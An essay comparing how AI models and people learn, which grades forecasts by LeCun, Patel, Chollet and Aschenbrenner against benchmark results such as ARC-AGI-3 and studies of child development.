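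LeCun's strongest forecast was that AI would never reach human-level intelligence "by just training on text". He based this on the amount of data a child sees. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes of information through the eyes, 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes in a large collection of text.

Elsewhere he assumed that the optic nerve carries only a twentieth as much, which gives about 10¹⁴ bytes. According to *AI for the Real World*, that is roughly the amount of text used to train a modern language model. This lower estimate removes the child's large advantage in data, but he drew the same conclusion from it. He can still argue that children learn things from sight that text leaves out, but the byte count no longer supports him.

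This forecast is also hard to test against events. Leading models are now trained on images as well as text, and with reinforcement learning. If one of them reaches human level, LeCun can fairly reply that it wasn't trained on text alone. Failures on particular questions are also weak evidence that a model trained only on text will never reach human level. The psychologist Gary Marcus had listed questions about everyday objects that GPT-2 got wrong. In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander put the same questions to a later version of GPT-3 to argue that larger models would stop making such errors.

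LeCun wanted AI to learn about the world by watching video instead, though he said in 2022 that nobody had really made this work. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tested whether video resembling a child's experience would help. The researchers trained a video model on recordings from cameras worn by three children and found no significant improvement on a test of intuitive physics. The recordings amounted to only 0.01% of the data used to train the best video models, so a longer record of childhood might do better. But models trained on vast amounts of internet video also remained below human level on such tests. LeCun may be right that text leaves out something important, but training on more video has not yet provided it.

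### Did AI run out of text?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated the total stock of public text written by people and projected the growth of training datasets. If the trends continued, datasets would grow to about the size of that stock between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers trained small models on unusually large amounts of text.

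That period has only just begun, so it's too early to judge whether the date was right. The common conclusion that AI progress would then slow depends on the further assumption that nothing can replace new human text. Villalobos and colleagues suggested that developers might instead generate text artificially, apply what a model learns in fields with plenty of data to other fields, or use existing text more efficiently.

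Developers started replacing human text before it ran out. Patel describes reinforcement learning as one way to make new data, since the model trains on its own successful attempts. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason developers pay many experts to write examples. The companies that supply these examples earn billions of dollars a year.

Their customers' models kept improving. In December 2025 Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful only at the slower rate predicted by skeptics. A shortage of ordinary text hadn't stopped progress by then, but it had made some progress more expensive and had made progress depend more on which skills developers chose to pay for.

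### Can AI learn on the job?

Patel thinks the most serious effect of the data gap comes after training. He argued in a 2025 essay that people are useful at work because they pick up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practice. A language model can learn his writing style during a session, but loses it when the session ends. He compared writing better instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next student a page of notes.

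The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and thinks users could get around much of the problem by giving a model hundreds of thousands of tokens of examples and notes, having it build its own tools, or returning to an earlier point in a conversation and trying again. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher also quoted there, agreed that learning on the job matters but thought something else limited AI at most useful tasks. He saw the difference from human learning as one of degree, since models were getting better at judging their own work and at learning from each correction.

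By December 2025 Patel had added an argument based on what developers were doing. They were spending heavily to train models in advance on web browsers, Excel and other workplace tools, and he said most of this would be pointless if they expected models to learn on the job soon. Patel accepted that it can make sense to teach a common tool once rather than have every copy of a model learn it separately. His argument is stronger for skills that only one company needs.

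Patel gave the example of a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel agreed, but pointed out that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist's next small task would need yet another training run.

Several people in this debate gave dates:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
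|---|---|---|
| Two Anthropic researchers, 2025 | AI can gather the records and file a person's taxes | End of 2026 |
| Patel, 2025 | Even odds that AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | Even odds that AI can learn on the job like a person | End of 2028 |
| Patel, 2025 | Even odds of the same | 2032 |
| Patel, 2026 | More demand for human software engineers than in 2026 | 2028 |

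None of these dates has passed. Patel and Kokotajlo largely agree about what current models lack, and Kokotajlo said that continual learning was their only serious disagreement. He expected AI to become an excellent programmer first, then speed up AI research so much that the remaining problems would take months instead of years to solve. Both start from the same comparison with human workers, so the four years between their dates come from his assumption about AI research.

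Patel also made less precise predictions in December 2025. He expected developers to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. By 2030, he expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all office work. He expected AGI within a decade or two, defining it as AI that can completely do 95% of office jobs.

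### One gap, three opposite forecasts

People who agree that AI learns inefficiently can disagree even more about what happens next. Byrnes believes that the brain uses a much better learning algorithm and that researchers could discover it. He guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could train and run a human-level AI with it. He takes human learning as proof that a better algorithm is possible, and he bases his low estimate of the computation needed mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does. If he's right, AI could improve very suddenly once somebody finds the algorithm.

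Bouchard also thinks current methods lack something fundamental, but expects that finding it will take a long time. Late in 2025, Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand. One of Bouchard's main examples was AlphaStar, which practiced StarCraft for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only 23 years of practice. Human opponents could also study AlphaStar's habits and adapt, while the program stayed the same.

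Bouchard argued that more computing couldn't make up the difference. By one calculation, another increase in reinforcement learning as large as the one developers had already made would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. But that assumes reinforcement learning doesn't become more efficient. The biological anchors report went wrong mostly by underestimating improvements in algorithms, and EfficientZero cut the amount of play needed to learn Atari games by a factor of 500. Such cases make odds of one in a thousand hard to defend, though they don't show that the next improvement will come soon.

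A third group expects larger models and more computing to be enough, with or without a better algorithm. One reader of the LessWrong essay expected hardware for models with a quadrillion parameters within three to five years. He thought AGI would likely arrive before models reached that size, though it would still be slow to learn difficult new skills. The essayist thought much of the gap came from unfair comparisons, and that closing the rest would probably take more computation than developers use now.

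We can't use the comparison with human learning to choose between these forecasts. Since people learn more efficiently than AI, we know that such learning is possible. But we can't infer from this how long researchers will take to find out how to make AI do it, or whether AI needs to learn that efficiently to do most of the work people do.

### Training once, using it a billion times

An AI can learn very inefficiently and still be economical, because developers train it once and can run as many copies as they like. Patel imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. That person would reach retirement age with most of the code still unread, and even after finishing could work on only one project at a time. A model can be trained on that much code in a single run, and its developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

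The arithmetic is simple. Let $F$ be the cost of teaching a model a skill, $h$ the cost of having a person do the task once and $c$ the cost of running the model once. Training the model saves money if the number of uses, $n$, satisfies

$$n > \frac{F}{h - c}$$

Suppose teaching a model to prepare a common tax return costs 50 million dollars. If an accountant charges 200 dollars per return and the model costs 10 dollars per return to run, the training pays for itself after about 263,000 returns. Now suppose the biologist's laboratory could train a model on its own slides for 50,000 dollars and save one dollar per slide. The laboratory would have to examine 50,000 slides to recover the cost, and it might change how it prepares them long before then.

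Training people is expensive too. Mowshowitz points out that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and several years of residency, and that many other employees aren't profitable for years. The main difference is that each new doctor has to repeat this training, while a developer who has taught a model a skill can copy the model at almost no cost. Even a thousandfold disadvantage in learning may therefore not matter if enough people want the skill.

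A reader of Patel's December essay extended this argument to learning on the job. A company with tens of thousands of copies of an AI at work could collect their experience, build practice tasks from it and retrain the model. The AI might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person but still learn a new job sooner, because so many copies would gather experience at once. He noted that a company couldn't teach an AI to win a war this way, because it can't send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars.

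### Where a lack of data slowed AI down

The amount of practice a person needs to learn a skill doesn't predict how hard that skill will be for AI. People take years to become good at mathematics and about 20 hours to learn to drive. AI does well at mathematics olympiads, as LeCun acknowledged in February 2026, but can't learn to drive the way a teenager does.

A more important factor is how easily developers can produce new experience and check the results. In a video game, the computer provides both the practice and the score, and programs can also check much of mathematics and code. A robot learning to fold laundry has to move real clothes, and somebody has to put the room back in order before it tries again. For privacy reasons, psychotherapists rarely record their sessions, so developers can't easily collect examples even though sessions take place every day.

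Even a large amount of data may not be enough for self-driving cars. Companies have recorded billions of miles, but most miles are uneventful, and a car can't safely learn by causing accidents. Developers therefore need enormous amounts of driving, or very good simulations, to cover the rare situations in which a mistake could kill someone.

Some jobs can move from the difficult group to the easier one if developers find a way to break them into smaller steps. Patel argued that learning to do taxes would be slow because a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done them correctly. Mowshowitz replied that a developer could train the model on short steps, such as finding a receipt or filling in a form, and check each one separately.

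Software engineering combines both kinds of work. AI developers can test code automatically and sell the same programming skills to millions of customers, but an engineer also has to learn how a particular company's systems work and what its users want. Patel bets that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI will make them more productive. Neither outcome would settle whether AI still learns poorly on the job, since demand could rise because cheaper software leads companies to order more of it, or fall because of a recession. To test his view of learning, we would have to give an AI several months in an unfamiliar company and see whether it improved as much as a new employee.

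## What happened when AI was scored on learning new games as quickly as people?

Researchers who enter the two-hour Atari benchmark can spend years tuning a program to its 26 games before the clock starts. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, wanted to test learning on tasks that neither a program nor its developers had seen. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Leaving out the weights he gave to different tasks, his formula has the form

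$$I \propto \text{average over tasks of } \frac{G}{P + E}$$

$G$ is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already met, $P$ is the relevant knowledge it starts with, and $E$ is the relevant experience it gets while learning. If two systems reach the same skill level, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice counts as more intelligent.

Nobody can measure $P$ and $E$ exactly for a person or a language model, so Chollet built tasks that require only knowledge almost everyone has from early childhood, for example, that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. All his benchmarks rest on the assumption that people and machines start on equal terms if no other knowledge helps.

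### From colored grids to games

Each task in Chollet's first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the tasks by brute-force search. Language models did worse, going from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a comment by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. It had trained on the benchmark's public examples, and unlike GPT-4o it reasoned at length before answering.

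ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules that take people about five minutes. o3 scored 3% on it, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By that December the top scores were 40 to 50%, according to Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, whose account appears in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. A year later Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize with 91.25% on hidden grid tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*.

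The foundation had come to doubt that such scores still measured efficient learning. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar grid tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. Chollet called this "preemptive brute forcing". By his formula, it adds so much experience that a high score no longer implies much intelligence. While solving one task, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of the colors, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. This suggests that its training had included a lot of ARC data.

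Some researchers have also done well with very little outside data. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu et al., 2025) treats each ARC-AGI-1 task as turning one picture into another. An ordinary image-processing network, trained from scratch on only ARC data and then trained further on each new task's examples, scored 60.4%, close to the human average. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short rules with the help of hand-built "core knowledge", and it scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at 30 seconds of ordinary computing per task. These results suggest that the right built-in assumptions, whether they come from a vision network's design or from a programmer, can replace much of the training otherwise used to reach a respectable score on ARC.

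### A game without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and mouse clicks. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to work out that one key turns a container and another applies paint, and that the aim is to copy a pattern shown in the corner.

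The designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures such as keys, which had helped the players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment. They also rejected any level that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries. They published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. Half of the hidden games are "semi-private", for testing commercial models, and the rest are for competitions. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help less.

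To get a human baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public at least $115 each for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for every game they completed. About ten people tried each game once. A game went into the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

This is all the foundation means when it says people can solve 100% of the games. The counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts on the public set, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of the 14 who tried another did.

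### Twice the moves for a quarter of the score

The benchmark counts moves, not minutes. Let $h$ be the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and $a$ the number the AI took. Under the current rule, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the AI's score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. An AI that also takes 10 scores 100%, and one that takes 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%. The foundation squares the ratio so that an AI can't earn half marks for taking twice as many actions as a person. In official tests, the foundation stops the AI after five times the baseline, which here is 50 actions, when a solution would score 4%.

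Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5. An AI that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + (4 \times 0.25)}{15} \approx 47\%$$

The overall score is the average over all the games.

The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level, and no level could score more than 100%. The foundation found that a lucky early choice could give that player a total that was very hard to match. It also noticed that someone who beat the baseline on every level but one still ended up below 100%. By April 2026 it had switched to the median player and raised the limit to 115%, which together added about half a percentage point to scores. (The formula printed in the foundation's paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and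 the current rules both say 115%.)

The median covers only players who completed the level, so 100% is well above what an average person would score. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A headline of "100% for people" and "under 1% for AI" therefore compared the share of games that somebody could solve with a score for how efficiently an AI solved them.

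### How much of the gap came from the harness?

Scores rose very quickly in 2026, but many of the published figures come from different games or different harnesses.

| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
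| GPT-6 Astra, September | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Semi-private | OpenAI's adapter | 99.9% |

Bigio and Sanders looked into Sol's low score because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. They changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarize old material instead of deleting it. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled, and it produced a sixth as much text.

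People in the San Francisco sessions could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so OpenAI's settings are fairer for a comparison with people. On those settings, Sol scored about ten points below the average tester. The foundation still has a good reason to keep its standard harness, because using one simple setup for every company makes the models comparable with one another. The foundation also expects a future AGI to manage with that harness by deciding for itself which notes to keep.

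A model's score with a harness can also partly reflect the intelligence of the people who built the harness. Researchers at Duke University built one with a few of the public games in mind, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. The model scored zero on another game with or without the harness. OpenAI's adapter seems less open to this objection, because it uses general features available to any developer.

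GPT-6 Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the reasoning setting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 96.7% in OpenAI's adapter with reasoning set to "none", but 62.7% in the standard harness with reasoning at maximum. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press, including TNW itself, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Astra was still a very large improvement over Sol, the previous model, in either harness. The score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in the standard harness, and probably from about 30% to 99% with OpenAI's settings, by Sanders's estimate in the Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra*.

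Scores rose again in November. GPT-6.2 Astra got 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness.

### What people forecast from the early gap

Chollet had long thought that language models were the wrong route to AGI. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived his earlier remark that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". In a 2024 interview summarized in *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet podcast*, he doubted that scaling up language models would solve ARC and said that existing methods had plateaued. In December of that year, o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1.

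Chollet can reply that o3 succeeded by reasoning at length, not just by being bigger. The foundation says that models without this ability still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. So he was largely right about which method had stalled, but people who took his view to mean that ARC would remain unsolved for years were wrong. Extending the trend would have been no more accurate, because at five percentage points in four years, language models would have needed another 64 years to get from 5% to 85%.

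AI Fire's *François Chollet just halved the AGI timeline* reports that Chollet moved his forecast for AGI from ten years away to five because models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems. He still argued that the era of simply scaling up models was over, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

Chollet wrote in February 2026 that he expected models to reach nearly the top score on ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. Readers replying to intenex on Hacker News quoted this forecast and his later comment that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) says that Astra led him to bring his AGI forecast forward again, but gives no new date.

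His one-year forecast was fairly good, and he may have been too hard on himself. Astra reached 99.9% after six months, but only with OpenAI's adapter. No model had saturated the benchmark on the standard harness by the end of November, and the forecast year wasn't over. The size of the gap between people and AI also had little to do with his forecast. He based it on a judgment about AI companies, that scores would rise fast if the big ones targeted ARC-AGI-3 as they had targeted ARC-AGI-2.

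The foundation did make one forecast from the human comparison itself, and it was wrong. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reported a clear gap between people and AI in action efficiency. The winning program there used about 256,000 actions to complete 18 levels. The foundation expected the gap to last, so that even an AI able to finish a game would need to explore much more than a person. Instead, once the latest models understood a game, they usually finished it in about as many actions as people. In OpenAI's adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average.

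An anonymous forum poster predicted that language models would score highly on ARC-AGI-3, that believers would hail this as nearly AGI, and that Chollet would accuse the companies of gaming the test and then release a fourth version. Much of this came true. OpenAI announced an "AGI era", and the foundation is working on its next benchmark. But rather than dismiss the result, the foundation called Astra a step change in what models can do, though it said Astra was not AGI.

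### Human speed, or a very long head start?

Within these games, there is a strong case that models now learn new tasks as quickly as people. Astra had to work out the rules and goals of hidden games, and it did so in fewer moves than a typical successful human player. It did this by noting where objects were, what each control did and which steps should come next, in a compact shorthand it invented as it played. Comparing the players with a fully trained model seems reasonable, because the players also had decades of earlier learning.

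But the score leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula because it counts only experience inside the game. Before the game, language models train on tens of thousands of times as many words as a person meets while growing up. Chollet tried to address this by designing games in which knowledge from that training wouldn't help. The history of the grid tasks shows how hard that is to guarantee, since a developer can generate practice games as well as practice grids. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on such games, because they can't inspect its training data.

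Earlier failures suggest that a huge amount of training isn't enough by itself. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were trained extensively but scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that they often mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. Opus finished the first level of one game with a mistaken theory, then got stuck on the second level because it kept using that theory. The standard harness probably made this worse, but Astra did far better on the same harness, so the model itself had improved, whether through a better general ability to revise a theory or more practice with games.

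Both readings can be true, because a model with an enormous head start can learn a new game in few moves and still be a very inefficient learner over its lifetime. For forecasting what AI will do at work, how quickly a model learns after training matters more, if that speed carries over from small games with fixed rules to messier tasks. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robust its ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

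One reason for doubt is that ARC-AGI-3's score ignores the time and computation a model uses between moves, and the game stays paused until the model acts. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempt. Many real tasks also don't pause while a model thinks. In DrivingBench, the car kept rolling while Astra worked out its next command.

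## Does AI progress resemble growing up from child to graduate?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that engineers build a machine like a child and then educate it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he estimated that programming an adult mind by hand would take about sixty people fifty years, even if they never had to throw anything away. A child's mind might be much easier to program, since he imagined that it had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try a better design. The machine would learn partly through rewards and punishments and partly through instructions in words.

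Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating a machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Measured in words, his estimate was far too low, since K2-Horizon's training text has about 75,000 times as many words as a person hears and reads while growing up. His general plan was much closer to current practice, in which developers start with an untrained network and teach it with text and rewards.

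Turing compared a machine at the start of its education to a child, and what mattered was its ability to learn. People who compare AI with children today are usually describing how well a finished model performs. If they call a language model a preschooler, they mean that it performs about as well as a four-year-old. OpenAI trained GPT-4 as a new network rather than continuing to train GPT-2, so the comparison describes a series of separate products. People who forecast from it expect the next product to perform like the next age group.

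### A ladder from preschool to PhD

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) includes a chart with effective compute on one vertical axis and stages of schooling on the other. He called GPT-2 a preschooler because it could produce a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five. GPT-3 could correct grammar and do very basic arithmetic, like an elementary-school child. GPT-4 beat most high-school students on standard college admission exams.

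| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 4 × 10²¹ | Preschooler |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | Elementary schooler |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | Smart high-schooler |
| Forecast for the end of 2027 | About 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute | PhD or expert |

Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, including one to two from better algorithms. He expected roughly five more by the end of 2027, along with more "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or time to reason. Because a similar increase had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-schooler, he thought the next one could produce something like a PhD graduate who could work as a colleague.

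The bridging assumption is that each tenfold increase in effective compute moves AI about equally far through a human upbringing. Aschenbrenner gave no formula, but his chart implies one. Suppose the preschooler is 4, the smart high-schooler is 17, and the increase between them was 5.25 orders of magnitude, the middle of his range. Then

$$\text{age} \approx 4 + 2.5\,n$$

where $n$ is the number of orders of magnitude above GPT-2. Adding five more after GPT-4 gives an age of about 29, old enough to have a PhD.

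A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so only GPT-3 tests this one. GPT-3 was about two orders of magnitude above GPT-2, where the line gives an age of 9, in agreement with Aschenbrenner's label. But that label wasn't based on a measurement, and other people chose different ones. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called GPT-3 "maybe toddler-level" and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler in an interview reported by Digital Trends. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4 to a college student. Three people who had worked at OpenAI placed GPT-3 anywhere from about age 2 to age 17.

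The labels also determine how fast AI seems to be growing up. Aschenbrenner wrote that AI was developing about three times as fast as a child. With Murati's labels, it went from age 2 to age 17 in under three years, which is more than five times as fast as a child.

The choice of test matters just as much. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner mentions a computer science PhD student, not fond of mathematics, who scored about 40% on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. GPT-4, his "smart high-schooler", scored 42.5% before its release and 52.9% in early 2023, so by that test it was already ahead of a PhD student. One student is a poor human baseline, but the example shows how easily a different test could have placed GPT-4 ten years higher on the scale from child to graduate.

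### Which of the forecasts came true?

Effective compute, the main input to Aschenbrenner's forecast, has grown about as fast as he expected. Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's measurements put the growth at about 10.7 times a year. At that rate, effective compute would increase nearly 90,000-fold from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, close to Aschenbrenner's best guess of 100,000-fold.

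| Forecast | Due | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates (Aschenbrenner) | 2025 or 2026 | True of exams, not of graduates' work in general |
| Models master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions (Aschenbrenner) | Within one or two generations of models | Met |
| PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks (Murati) | About the end of 2025 | Met for exam questions |
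| AI can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer (Aschenbrenner) | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

The forecast about college graduates is the hardest to grade because "outpace" could mean several things. AI outscores most graduates on written exams, and it reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. But a new graduate gets better at a job over several months by learning how the company works, and language models still did this poorly when Patel reviewed their progress in December 2025. Graduates can also do physical work, such as stocking shelves or looking after children. Aschenbrenner allowed that robotics might take longer, so AI's weakness at physical work shouldn't count for much against his forecast, but its weakness at learning on the job should.

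When he wrote, the best model scored about 60% on GPQA, and people with PhDs in the relevant field scored about 80%. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later reached 94.3%. Murati made her forecast at Dartmouth College in June 2024. When asked for a date, she said, "A year and a half, let's say," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. GPT-5 came out within that time and scored 88.4% on GPQA, so her forecast was right if judged only by performance on exam questions.

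*Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard posted two years after Aschenbrenner's essay of the same title, rated three of his major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one, that open-source models would fade, has nothing to do with how AI compares with people.

The comparison with school levels contributed little to Aschenbrenner's correct forecasts. He expected models to master GPQA because they had mastered earlier benchmarks so quickly, and he repeatedly told readers to trust the trend lines. A forecaster could have extended the same trends without calling GPT-4 a high-schooler.

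The essay's comparisons with how people think and study were more useful for predicting the next two years of AI progress than its comparison with students' ages. Aschenbrenner asked readers to imagine answering a hard math problem with the first thing that came to mind, which was roughly how language models had to answer. He also wrote that a student reads a dense textbook slowly, discusses it with friends and keeps trying practice problems until one works, while a model in training skims the whole book once. In both cases he identified something that models lacked and developers could add. By December 2024 OpenAI's o3 was reasoning at length before answering, and developers came to rely heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Aschenbrenner knew of rumors that companies were already trying such methods, so he was partly describing current research.

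### Do models learn in the order children do?

If AI grew up as people do, it would acquire the abilities of young children before those of teenagers. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, checked this for grammar. They trained 48 copies of a small GPT-2 model, each from a different random start, and tested each copy every 100 training steps, mostly with pairs of sentences like those in BLiMP. The copies learned the skills in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.74.

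The team compared the models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children between 18 months and nearly six years old, whose speech other researchers had recorded at home. The children mastered simple sentences first, then questions with words such as "who" and "what", and then relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw". Of the 48 copies, 46 learned to match a verb to its subject in these three structures in the same order as the children. If the order had been random, about eight copies would have matched.

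However, the copies began improving on all three structures at once, at different speeds, rather than mastering one before starting on the next. They also passed the relative-clause test partly by matching the verb to the nearest noun, a shortcut that works for "the cat of the lady is hungry" because both nouns are singular. When one noun was singular and the other plural, the copies did no better than chance on relative clauses. A larger GPT-2, trained on more than 200 times as much text, got over 75% of such cases right.

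This modestly supports the idea that AI follows the human order within a single subject. The evidence covers only three structures, and the children had to produce them while the models only had to judge them. Evanson and colleagues also note that simple sentences are more common in text than nested ones. Children and models may therefore share an order because both encounter the simple structures more often. If so, the shared order wouldn't help a forecaster predict when AI will learn to reason about objects or tie a shoelace.

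Across different kinds of ability, the order in which children develop looks nearly reversed in AI. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 models that handle both images and text on 12 abilities, arranged by the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of child development. One early ability is object permanence, or knowing that a hidden thing still exists. The researchers tested it with videos in which somebody hides a ball under one of several cups and moves the cups around. A late ability is mechanical reasoning, such as working out what a machine will do from the state of its parts.

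People did well at every stage, but the models did significantly better on the late abilities than on the early ones. Increasing model size also improved the early abilities less, or not at all. A stage theory implies that early abilities support later ones, yet the models' scores on advanced abilities didn't correlate with their scores on the basic abilities that should support them. The order of the stages is debatable. Li and colleagues put understanding what other people want in the last stage, although infants already understand something of other people's actions. But moving that ability to an earlier stage wouldn't explain why the models did badly on object permanence and other early abilities.

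*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) compared models with children more directly. Its 388 questions are based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, and they need hardly any language. Some involve following a tangled line to its end or finding the one shape that differs from the rest. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and in a pilot study it was about 20% behind six-year-olds. The same model scored 92.8% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images.

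| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a flat pattern | 100% | 52.5% | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Find the different item | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |

Some of this gap may arise because the models had to reply in words, while people often solve a maze by drawing on it. When Chen and colleagues had image and video generators draw their answers, the results were promising on some tasks that were hard for language models, though the generators were still unreliable.

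These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do much better, as they have on ARC-AGI-3. But even if a model now scores 100% on BabyVision, AI still passed the college-level questions before it could do a six-year-old's puzzles.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec described this reversal in *Mind Children* in 1988. He observed that it was fairly easy to get a computer to play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but extremely hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

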